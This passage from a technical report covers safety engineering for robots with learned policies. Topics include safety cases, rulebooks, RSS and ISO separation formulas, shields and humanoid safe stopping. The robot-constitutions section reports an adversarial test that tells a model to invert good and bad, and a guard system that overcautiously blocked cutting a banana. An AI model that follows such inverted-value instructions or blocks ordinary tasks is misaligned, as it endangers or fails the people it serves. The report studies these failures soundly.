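No maker of robots with learned policies appears to have published a full safety case, or a set of SPIs with thresholds and results, in 2025 or 2026. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, has come closer than most to describing its approach. In *Built for the Real World*, the company says it wants to measure how well its AI performs, identify the causes of failures and monitor deployed robots for new ones. It also explains how earlier safeguards fell short. For example, an external safety controller could make the robot fall if communication failed, so Agility moved the controller on board and added a controlled stop. The article gives no performance figures or thresholds.

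Agility's operating record is also short. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 operating hours and nine current customer sites. Even if nobody had been hurt in 65,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be about 46 per million hours. The earlier robots also worked behind barriers, whereas Agility designed its new model, Digit 5, to work near people without barriers. The earlier hours are therefore weak evidence for Digit 5's main safety claim.

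Agility is also using an inspection laboratory run by NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's safety computer. The laboratory checks the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before a separate certification company makes the final assessment. The standards NVIDIA names for this work include IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, but not UL 4600. The laboratory is accredited, but outsiders can examine little because NVIDIA provides its note on using the platform for safety only under a confidentiality agreement.

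Figure AI, another American humanoid maker, planned in early 2025 to publish quarterly safety reports, according to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. Robert Gruendel, who announced the plan, sued in November 2025, claiming that the company had fired him as head of product safety days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that a safety plan he had presented to investors was "gutted" as a funding round closed, according to The Rundown Robotics. Figure AI denies the claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

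### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

Critics of safety cases argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known version of this argument is in Nancy Leveson's 2011 paper on safety cases in certification and regulation, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still cites. Leveson argues that safety engineers add the most value when they try to show that a system is unsafe. Another danger is that a company writes the safety case for its records and makes design decisions without using it.

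In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had widely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

*Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk based on interviews with 36 experts at 18 companies that develop safety cases. The pitfalls included problems with documentation, poor communication and weak argumentation. An accident and a set of interviews show that safety cases can fail, but not how often, or whether companies without them do better. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter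 and renaming them "risk cases".

Independent review is the most obvious remedy, and UL 4600 includes it, but it can fail. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, for failing in that role. A reviewer needs enough time, access to the raw data and the freedom to reject the safety case. For the warehouse robot, the reviewer would also need to choose some of the test scenes and watch the trials, since the maker's selection may leave out crouching workers again.

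Engineers can also write their doubts into the safety case, as Ratiu and colleagues do with their challenges. Next to the claim about hands, the maker could write "the second camera may miss the same gloves as the first" and leave the claim open until someone tests this. This makes a weakness harder to forget, though the team can record only the doubts it has thought of.

Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are a stronger safeguard in one respect, because field data can show that the people who wrote the safety case were wrong. They work well for failures to detect a hand, which occur often enough to count, but poorly for serious injuries, which are too rare. The easiest response to a breach is to raise the threshold, so the maker should fix the thresholds before release and have the independent assessor approve any later change.

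## What counts as correct behaviour where there is no traffic law

The warehouse robot's safety case counts events that are plainly wrong, such as a gripper closing on a hand. But if the robot passes 40 cm from a worker, or hands over a knife blade first without cutting anyone, a tester needs a standard to decide whether that was correct. For a car, much of that standard comes from traffic law.

### What traffic law does for a self-driving car

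Developers derive requirements from traffic law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), software labels a scenario with features such as "urban road" and retrieves every legal provision whose conditions the scenario meets. A language model then sorts the provisions into required and forbidden behaviour, using wording such as "should" and "not allowed". The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites researchers who have rewritten traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when, so that a computer can check whether a drive follows them.

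The law also lets a tester mark a result as a pass or a fail. A car that drives through a red light has failed, and the tester does not have to judge whether stopping would have been wise. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel "safely and legally", according to the government consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that a new UN regulation requires manufacturers to show compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and in real-world trials.

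Traffic law helps establish who was at fault after a collision. If two cars collide at a junction, the priority rules usually show which one should have waited. The British draft also makes a regulated company responsible for whether a self-driving vehicle complies with the safety principles.

Traffic law doesn't cover everything, so regulators fall back on the standard of a competent and careful driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the new UN rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as such a driver. The standard is vague. The draft global text sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Participants in British government workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

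However, driving examiners apply this standard for a living, whereas nobody examines people on tasks such as handing over a knife. The framework British examiners use to assess drivers is now the basis for a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner.

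### The argument that robots have no such reference

The argument has three premises:

- No general code covers how to hand over a knife, pass a person in an aisle or stack a box.
- The specification of a robot that does these things is therefore incomplete.
- An incomplete specification is itself a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

If all three hold, a robot with a learned policy has an insufficiency before anyone tests it, and the testers have no criteria for judging its behaviour.

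Warehouses already have some traffic rules. American workplace regulations require permanent aisles to be marked, and forklift drivers to slow down and sound the horn where they cannot see ahead. British regulations require employers to organise a workplace so that pedestrians and vehicles can move around safely. Many sites add speed limits, one-way aisles and painted walkways. Together, these rules are close to a traffic law for the robot's moving base. If a site gives pedestrians priority, for example, a robot that forces a worker to step aside has broken a rule.

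The rules give much less guidance for the arm. The stacking rule specifies a result but no method, and a tester cannot be sure that a stack is secure just because it is standing. Some rules also assume a human driver, so someone has to rewrite them before they can apply to a robot.

Product standards for personal-care robots come closer to covering the handover of a knife. In its guidance on ISO 13482, ISO (2019) treats handing over an object as intended contact. The manufacturer should keep forces low enough to avoid pain or discomfort, and plan how contact begins and ends. As with the box cutter, though, limiting force does not by itself make a knife safe. ISO also assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, provided the owner uses it as intended. This assigns responsibility for the robot's decisions, but does not determine whether a worker who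 stepped into its lane should have given way. ISO classes warehouse mobile robots as industrial, so this guidance would not formally apply to them.

Operating procedures can be more specific. *LabGuard* (2026) collects 203 safety rules for laboratory robots and links each to a formal condition that software can monitor while the robot works. Of these rules, 71 come from safety manuals and 82 from chemical hazard statements and reference works. Experts wrote the other 50 with robot controllers in mind, which suggests that documents written for people left some gaps.

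A robot maker can write its own specification of correct behaviour without a public code. In ISO's cruise-control example, the developers, not the legislature, failed to specify the following distance. The maker of a warehouse robot limited to ten tasks could define correct behaviour for each task, but a maker could not do this for a vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts any request.

The third premise is true only of gaps that contribute to hazardous behaviour. Failing to specify which way a carton's label should face, for example, is not a SOTIF problem. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the maker of a general-purpose robot probably has many dangerous gaps in its specification and no outside document that would reveal most of them.

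### Written rules for robot models

Because robot models can take text as input, developers have tried giving them rules in plain language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a rule set a constitution and places it in the model's prompt. The paper's benchmark, ASIMOV, gives the model a description of a situation, often with an image, and a question about whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the rules. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements.

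The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare hundreds of constitutions. They also ran an "adversary" test, telling the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal agreement (%) | Adversary agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Two lines, titled "Good Person" | 88.8 | 61.3 |
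| 32 rules generated from images | 79.1 | 58.4 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 |

In the normal test, the 32 rules did worse than no constitution, even though the comparison favours constitutions because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The longest set, at about 298,000 characters, did no better than the two lines about a good person. This gives some support to a robot equivalent of the competent and careful driver, at least while the model's own judgement is sound. The detailed rules helped much more when that judgement was unsound.

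These scores measure how well the system judges a described instruction, not how a robot moves. A live version of the system blocked someone from cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues leave conflicts between rules to future work.

A model can recognise danger and still break a written limit. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading models identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. When given limits for a particular robot body, such as a maximum of 10 kg per arm, and asked to point to objects in an image that the robot could safely handle, models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Models with extra training on reasoning about such limits beat all the others tested.

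*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains over earlier models in following safety instructions, and says that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. Yet the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical applications. *ARC* (2026) adds that a benchmark for models does not determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

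Recent tests also allow for responses other than obeying or refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six: carrying out the request, refusing, asking for clarification, acting within constraints, recovering without help and calling a person. If a worker asks for a knife, refusing is safe but useless, and the robot should probably act within a constraint by offering the handle.

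A tester can grade a robot's actions as well as its answers. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated scenarios with 388 safety risks. Each task has conditions that must hold either before a particular action or at the end of the task. These conditions give a clear pass or fail without relying on a law, but somebody had to write them for every task.

### Ranked rules

Even on the road, driving safely can require breaking a rule. Li and colleagues report the 2026 SAE panel's view that a car may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, or briefly exceed a very low speed limit in a parking area so that it doesn't become an obstruction. They want regulators to require a transparent hierarchy of principles that shows when safety overrides a rule. Robot makers therefore need to rank their principles too, even though they lack the list of rules that car makers have.

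Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a format for one while working at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule r gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x), where zero means full compliance. The score for speeding might be the time spent above the limit, and the score for hitting someone might be the energy transferred to the person's body. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule with

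r(x) > r(y)

there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with

r′(x) < r′(y)

In a simple ranked list, this means comparing the outcomes on the top rule and moving down only when they tie.

One example ranks collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, an idea Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also uses. This ranking would be a bad rule for the warehouse, because machine designers have to protect workers who make foreseeable mistakes.

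The warehouse robot could have five rules. Suppose it is level with a fire exit when it detects a worker crouching at the edge of its lane. It cannot reverse because another robot is close behind. It can wait for about a minute, squeeze past the worker while staying in the lane, or cross a painted line into an empty walkway. The table gives illustrative violation scores.

| Rule, highest first | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
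|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit anyone (joules transferred) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Keep fire exits clear (seconds blocked) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Stay 50 cm from people (cm too close) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 4. Stay in the robot lane (seconds outside) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Deliver on time (seconds late) | 60 | 0 | 3 |

The robot can wait, squeeze past or cross the line, and all three options tie on the first rule. The second rule eliminates waiting and the third eliminates squeezing past, so the robot should cross the line, which seems like the right result.

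Now suppose a second worker is standing in the walkway, so that crossing the line would bring the robot 40 cm too close. Waiting is still the worse option under the second rule, so the robot should squeeze past 20 cm from the crouching worker. That is a poor decision when there is no fire. The site could rank clearance above fire exits except when the alarm is sounding. The robot would then wait in the second case and still cross the line in the first. *ScenicRules* (2026) allows similar changes of priority on the road, such as letting an ambulance on duty drive against traffic.

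The list also fails when someone leaves a pallet in the lane, away from any exit. The robot will wait indefinitely rather than leave the lane for four seconds, because no amount of delay outweighs the fourth rule. This is the same failure as the car that obstructs a parking area. A limit on how long the robot may block an aisle, ranked above the lane rule, would fix it.

A ranked rule set is feasible for a few tasks, and working through conflicts exposes bad priorities before a robot acts on them. It would not have saved the crouching worker in the original accident, because the robot failed to recognise the worker. The rules are also harder to apply to a VLA, which outputs movements directly, than to nuTonomy's planner, which used them to compare possible paths. They would be most useful for scoring recorded trials, where the tester knows where everyone was.

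### Who should write the rules

Each site could write its own rules. A tester could then check the robot's log against exact limits, such as staying out of the walkway and at least 50 cm from people. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE-SMART, a method that turns written safety requirements into formal checks on recorded robot movements. Rules can also be fitted to the site. Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory may want robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work close to people. But a pass at one site is little evidence that the robot will behave correctly at the next, and a small integrator may write poor rules.

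Learning norms from human demonstrations would avoid much of the work of writing a code. If recordings showed that workers nearly always leave 60 cm when they pass each other, a tester could flag a robot that leaves 30 cm. But the tester could check only whether the robot behaves like the people in the recordings, who may be in a hurry or reach over each other. The British draft principles address this problem for cars by asking that human data come from drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and "follow traffic rules". A robot maker cannot select people who follow the rules where there are none, so demonstrations cannot replace a code entirely. People may also want more room from a robot than from a colleague.

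An agreed industry rule book would let a laboratory run the same pass-or-fail tests on every maker's robot, so buyers could compare the results. It could also state who should give way, which would help to settle fault. Its weakness is that the rules would be general. One of the British draft principles is that vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner", and a robot rule that general would leave the tester to decide what counts as predictable in an aisle.

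The best option seems to be a combination, which the rulebook format allows. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook with local additions, and ranking distances learned from data below fixed safety rules. They prove that adding a rule at the bottom never reverses an existing strict preference between outcomes. A site could therefore add a preferred route at the bottom without undoing the laboratory's comparisons, but a new rule near the top would require new tests. The base could start with the few actions that are both common and dangerous. For handing over a knife, it might require the robot to offer the handle and let go only once the person has a firm grip. A laboratory could check this with a dummy hand and a force sensor.

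## Mathematical safety rules from driving applied to robots

A rule such as "stay 50 cm from people" is easy to check, but a robot that obeys it at full speed may still be unable to stop in time. The distance a machine needs depends on its speed, brakes and reaction time, and on what the other party does next. Car engineers have a formula for this distance, with a proof, and machinery engineers have one that differs mainly in its assumptions about people.

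### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of driving safety that defines safe distances and how a vehicle must respond when a distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can rule out every collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision.

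When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v, the speed of the rear car, and u, the speed of the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- B, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

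The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it brakes.

Suppose the warehouse robot follows another robot, both at 1.5 m/s. The follower responds within 0.3 seconds, brakes at 2 m/s² and cannot accelerate because it is already at top speed. If the robot in front brakes at no more than 3 m/s², the safe distance is 0.64 m. If the robot in front could stop instantly, for example by hitting a rack, the last term would be zero and the safe distance would be 1.01 m.

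When the distance falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not set off.

The proof is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. At the moment the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop, so if it responds properly, it either regains a safe distance or stops before it touches the car in front. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe, so the guarantee has no time limit.

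But the guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B and does not roll backwards. Otherwise, the rear car can hit it without having broken a rule. Under RSS, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible for a collision. A car must also make up for someone else's mistake if it can do so without causing another accident. This requirement matters in a workplace, where people on foot often make mistakes.

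### Choosing the assumptions

Somebody has to choose B. If it is infinite, every car in front counts as a stationary wall and traffic cannot flow normally, but if it is low, the proof covers too few real cases. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, deals with such choices. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the properties of other road users' motion that a developer's safety model must take into account, such as top speed, braking and response time. IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

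The developer still has to find the numerical values. A German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The studies that IEEE reviewed report pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere, and one study reports a much faster runner.

IEEE's sample assumptions about pedestrians depend on the scenario. They include a minimum braking rate for someone coming towards the vehicle, so the model may assume that the person will slow down. For someone crossing the vehicle's path, they cover top speed, turning and response time but not braking. Both cases occur in a warehouse, where a worker may walk down the aisle towards the robot or step out from between two racks.

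The standard applies only to road vehicles. According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, it does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. A robot maker could use that procedure but would need to rewrite the scenarios.

### The robot formula

Speed and separation monitoring is a robot safeguard that keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 made it binding. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) spells out its terms. For a robot that brakes steadily, they come to

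S = h(T + v/b) + vT + v²/2b + C + Z

Here h is the person's speed towards the robot, v the robot's speed towards the person, T the robot's reaction time and b its braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's detection line before the sensor responds, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1.05 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.68 m in that time. The robot covers 0.45 m before it brakes and 0.56 m while braking. The total is 2.69 m, before adding C and Z.

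In the robot formula, the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, whereas in RSS an oncoming road user is expected to brake as well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give sample values for a pedestrian, who may speed up at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and then brakes at 2 m/s². The table applies these values to the worker.

| Assumption about the worker | Worker covers | Safe distance |
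|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking until the robot stops (robot formula) | 1.68 m | 2.69 m |
| Walks on for 0.5 s, then brakes | 1.44 m | 2.45 m |
| Speeds up for 0.5 s, then brakes (full RSS) | 2.74 m | 3.75 m |

Assuming that the worker will stop reduces the required separation by only 24 cm, and by nothing if the worker may speed up first. The assumption matters more for machines that stop slowly. If a heavy vehicle took three seconds to react and stop, a worker who kept walking would cover 4.8 m, while one who braked would still cover only 1.44 m.

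The robot formula makes the better assumption for the warehouse robot, because a worker walking backwards with a pallet truck will not brake for a robot, and covering that case adds only 24 cm. The choice of walking speed matters as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes that people approach a small arm at no more than 0.8 m/s, which gives a distance of about 35 cm. At 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need about 53 cm.

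The robot can keep moving when someone is closer than 2.69 m, provided it slows down enough. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, engineers can solve the formula for the highest safe speed at the current distance. If we again leave out C and Z, the warehouse robot could drive at up to 1.1 m/s when a person is 2 m away and up to 0.43 m/s at 1 m. It would have to stand still at 48 cm.

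### Being at rest before a collision

In robotics, passive safety means that a robot is always at rest before any collision, though someone may still walk into it. Speed and separation monitoring is designed to achieve the same property and, under the same assumptions, gives the same 2.69 m.

Passive friendly safety is stricter because the robot must also stop early enough to leave the other party room to avoid the collision. If the worker needs 1.44 m to notice the stationary robot and stop, the required distance grows to 4.13 m. This is excessive for an alert person on foot, who can walk round the robot. It makes more sense where the other party is a loaded forklift, or where the robot would stop just behind a blind corner.

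Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer proved both properties for wheeled robots in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013). They described the robot's control decisions and continuous motion in one mathematical model, and used theorem-proving software to check that no permitted decision could lead to a collision while the robot was moving. Their proof allows for limited errors in the robot's measured position and in its brakes and motors. The proof covers only the model, so the maker still has to show that the real robot brakes at least as well as the model assumes, for example on a dusty floor.

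### What changes for an arm

RSS treats a car as a single body with a direction of travel. An arm has several links that move at once, and the elbow can swing towards one person while the gripper moves away from another. Every link, the gripper and any object it carries must therefore satisfy the formula. If the arm turns at one radian per second, a point 1.2 m from the joint moves at 1.2 m/s. If the base also drives at 1.5 m/s in the same direction, that point approaches a person at 2.7 m/s.

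RSS handles several cars by calculating a braking limit for each one and applying the strictest. This works because braking for one car never conflicts with braking for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change to the rules, such as having a car speed up when another approaches from behind, would break this property. A robot arm keeps the property if it always responds by slowing down along its current path. If it retreats from people instead, moving away from one worker may bring it closer to another.

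No separation formula allows contact, so tasks such as handing over a carton need the alternative safeguard, power and force limiting, which limits how hard the robot may press or strike. Engineers can turn the limit into a maximum speed:

v = F / √(kμ), where μ = mM / (m + M)

F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body region, m the effective mass of the moving robot parts with their load, and M that of the body region. For the chest, k is about 25 newtons per millimetre and M about 40 kg. ISO/TS 15066 permits 140 newtons when a robot traps the chest and twice that for a brief blow. If a cautious integrator sets F at 140 newtons for both, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could move at up to 0.31 m/s. Holding an 8 kg carton would lower the limit to 0.25 m/s. The safety controller therefore needs the mass of whatever the gripper holds, or it must always apply the limit for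 the heaviest permitted load.

This calculation applies to transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part against something, and the force depends on how hard the motors keep pushing. ISO 10218 now requires integrators to measure forces and pressures in contact applications instead of relying on calculation alone. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* adds that at higher speeds, keeping people and robots apart will often remain the better choice. Neither safeguard solves the box cutter problem described earlier.

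### Shields around a learned policy

Nobody can prove that a vision-language-action model (VLA) will always choose a safe movement, but a program called a shield can check each movement before the robot carries it out. The shield calculates everywhere the robot could be during the VLA's next command and an emergency stop straight afterwards, and everywhere a person could get to in the same time. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot carries out the command. If they do, it carries out the stop that the shield checked in the previous step, so it always has a safe response available, as a car does under RSS.

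Suppose the warehouse robot's arm moves at 1 m/s, the policy's next movement lasts 0.1 seconds, the sensors lag by another 0.1 seconds and the arm can stop in 0.2 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, a hand reaching at 2 m/s covers 80 cm and the arm covers 30 cm. The shield therefore blocks the movement if a hand is within 1.1 m in the arm's direction of travel, regardless of how the policy selected it. This would block nearly every handover unless the shield switched to a force limit at close range.

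Thumm and Althoff built a shield of this kind for robot arms in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) and tested it in simulation with recorded human movements. The shield was also active during training, and the policy learned better because collisions no longer ended its attempts early. When a shield is added to a policy trained without one, sudden stops put the arm in positions that the training data may not contain.

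*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler method that adjusts the robot's movement instead of blocking it. The method uses a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of a safe region. Ordinary separation monitoring assumes that the person keeps moving at a constant speed, but this method also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between them and the robot during a worst-case stop. Of the two versions compared, the one that mainly adjusts the robot's speed had a 63% lower average deviation from the planned path and avoided excessive evasive movements. The paper does not test the method on a learned policy, though this kind of filter could adjust the commands from one.

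### When stopping is dangerous

All these guarantees end with the robot at rest and depend on a robot at rest being harmless. A minimal risk condition is a stable state that a system enters to reduce risk when it cannot continue its task. For a car, this may mean parking at the roadside, where it stays put without power, but an arm holding a load has no equally simple option.

Suppose a suction gripper can hold 120 newtons and the arm is moving an 8 kg carton sideways at 1 m/s. The carton's weight takes up 78 newtons. Stopping within 2.5 cm requires a deceleration of 20 m/s², which adds a sideways force of 160 newtons and tears the carton loose. Stopping over 10 cm adds only 40 newtons, and the combined force of about 88 newtons is within the gripper's capacity. The safety distance therefore has to include the longer stop. Even then, the stopped arm is still holding a heavy box in the air,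 and lowering it would reduce the risk unless someone is underneath. If the arm has trapped a worker's hand against the pallet, the safest action is to back off, because staying still keeps the hand trapped.

Legged robots are harder still. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid at Siemens. A light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller send the robot a wireless stop command. In an ordinary machine, the stop command would open a pair of switches that cut the power. Siemens calculates about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours for such a pair. Cutting the humanoid's power would make it fall over, so it has to keep balancing. It does this with a control policy that has no known failure rate and runs on a computer that is not safety-rated. Ding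 and colleagues therefore do not claim a Performance Level (PL) for the complete system.

Stopping more abruptly can also make matters worse, because a humanoid with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 m in that time, and the robot's workspace measured only 3 by 1.5 metres. They also cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

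In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the automotive concept of a minimal risk condition directly to humanoid robots. Their minimal risk condition is a stable standing posture with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A robot carrying a carton would have to put it down first. They replay recorded robot states in simulation, trigger the stop from each, and train a model to predict whether the robot would reach that posture without a fall or collision. The robot can then stop before it enters a state from which it could no longer do so safely.

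*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned stopping policy that can take over from any other policy. On a simulated G1 humanoid, it stopped safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, which were taken from recorded human movements not seen in training. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and fell at 2 to 3 m/s.

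The robot attempts the stop only if two learned estimates are both favourable. Otherwise, it switches to a mode that only damps its joints as it falls. The check wrongly approved 3.89% of the states from which the robot could not stop, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If both figures come from the same test, the check must have rejected about 35% of the states from which the robot could have stopped, which would make it fall unnecessarily.

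These results are useful for a robot in a fenced area, but they are far from machinery practice. If a humanoid made one emergency stop every 100 hours and 3.6% of those stops failed, it would fall 360 times per million hours. Slow walking on a flat floor should be easier than the test movements, which included running and dancing, but nobody has shown that it is hundreds of times easier. Until somebody does, the site has to treat a fall as a normal outcome of an emergency stop and keep people further away than the robot's own height.

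### Robots that freeze

If a robot plans for everything a person could do, it may find no safe way forward. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, their 2010 paper on robots in crowds. The warehouse robot would face it in a two-metre aisle, where it can hardly leave more than half a metre between itself and a worker. It must stand still at 48 cm, and measurement allowances would make it stop farther away. Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety products, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that safety layers are designed for a worst case that "rarely exists" and so constantly restrict safe behaviour.

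Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about cars, and propose assuming less than the worst case. Trautman and Krause likewise argue that a robot should expect people to make room for it, as they do for one another. This expectation is reasonable for planning a route through a crowd, but a poor basis for a safety function, because the worker most at risk is the one who has not noticed the robot. A better remedy is to keep the worst-case assumption but change how the robot responds. It can slow down gradually as someone approaches, and at close range switch to a speed at which contact stays within the force limits. It would then creep past the worker instead of blocking the aisle. This works for the base with its arm folded and empty, but less well when the robot carries something hard or sharp.

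### Errors in perception

A proof about distances does not protect a person whom the robot has not detected. The robot that hit the crouching worker could have had a perfect RSS program, because the program cannot check the distance to a worker who is missing from its input. IEEE 2846 excludes this problem, and the allowance Z in the robot formula covers a 10 cm error in a worker's measured position but not a failure to detect the worker.

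The mathematics can account for some perception errors. Engineers can add a known limit on position error to the distance, as Mitsch and colleagues did in their proof. RSS also requires a vehicle to allow for a road user in any place it cannot see, moving at up to a reasonable speed. If a rack blocks the warehouse robot's view until a person is 1 m away, the robot should pass that spot at no more than 0.43 m/s.

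Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use redundancy to catch objects in plain view that a sensor misses, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect each object. If each subsystem missed a dangerous object about once in 32,000 hours, and their misses were independent, both would miss one at the same time about once in a billion hours. The researchers estimate that validating such a design would take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This saving again depends on independence, and a single stack of cartons can make both subsystems fail at once.

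The proof is still useful because it narrows what the maker has to test. With a verified distance rule and a shield, the maker only has to test whether the driving base's sensors detect people in time and whether its brakes perform as assumed. A safety scanner provides far more convincing evidence of timely detection than a trained camera model does.

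## Evidence from automated forklifts, airport tractors and farm machines

Automated forklifts, airport baggage tractors and farm machines also have to detect people and brake in time, and engineers have tested some of them with methods from ISO 21448 (SOTIF). These machines resemble both cars and robots. They drive, often outdoors and with heavy loads, so most of their hazards would be familiar to a car engineer. But like the warehouse robot, they work mainly on private ground, under machinery law and beside workers. Their owners can close a route or train the staff, which a car maker can't do on a public road.

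The boundaries are not sharp. Some port and logistics vehicles use public roads between private sites. In the EU, tractors have had their own regulation, separate from the law for other farm machinery. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) note in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* that neither law addresses autonomous vehicles. The new Machinery Regulation is the first European law to do so.

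### How the AWARD project chose its tests

The most detailed results come from AWARD, an EU-funded project on driverless freight vehicles for bad weather. *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* (Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of four vehicles at a proving ground in St. Valentin, Austria.

The team started from each vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). They listed road layouts, surfaces, weather, light and obstacles, and rated each entry 0, 0.5 or 1 for how likely it was and how severe its effects could be. An icy road, for example, scored 0.5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. Combining the entries and removing impossible combinations left more than 1,000 scenarios per vehicle. The team used the ratings to decide which to test. Unlike the first round of the SPIDER study, this method covers combinations of conditions, but only conditions that somebody listed.

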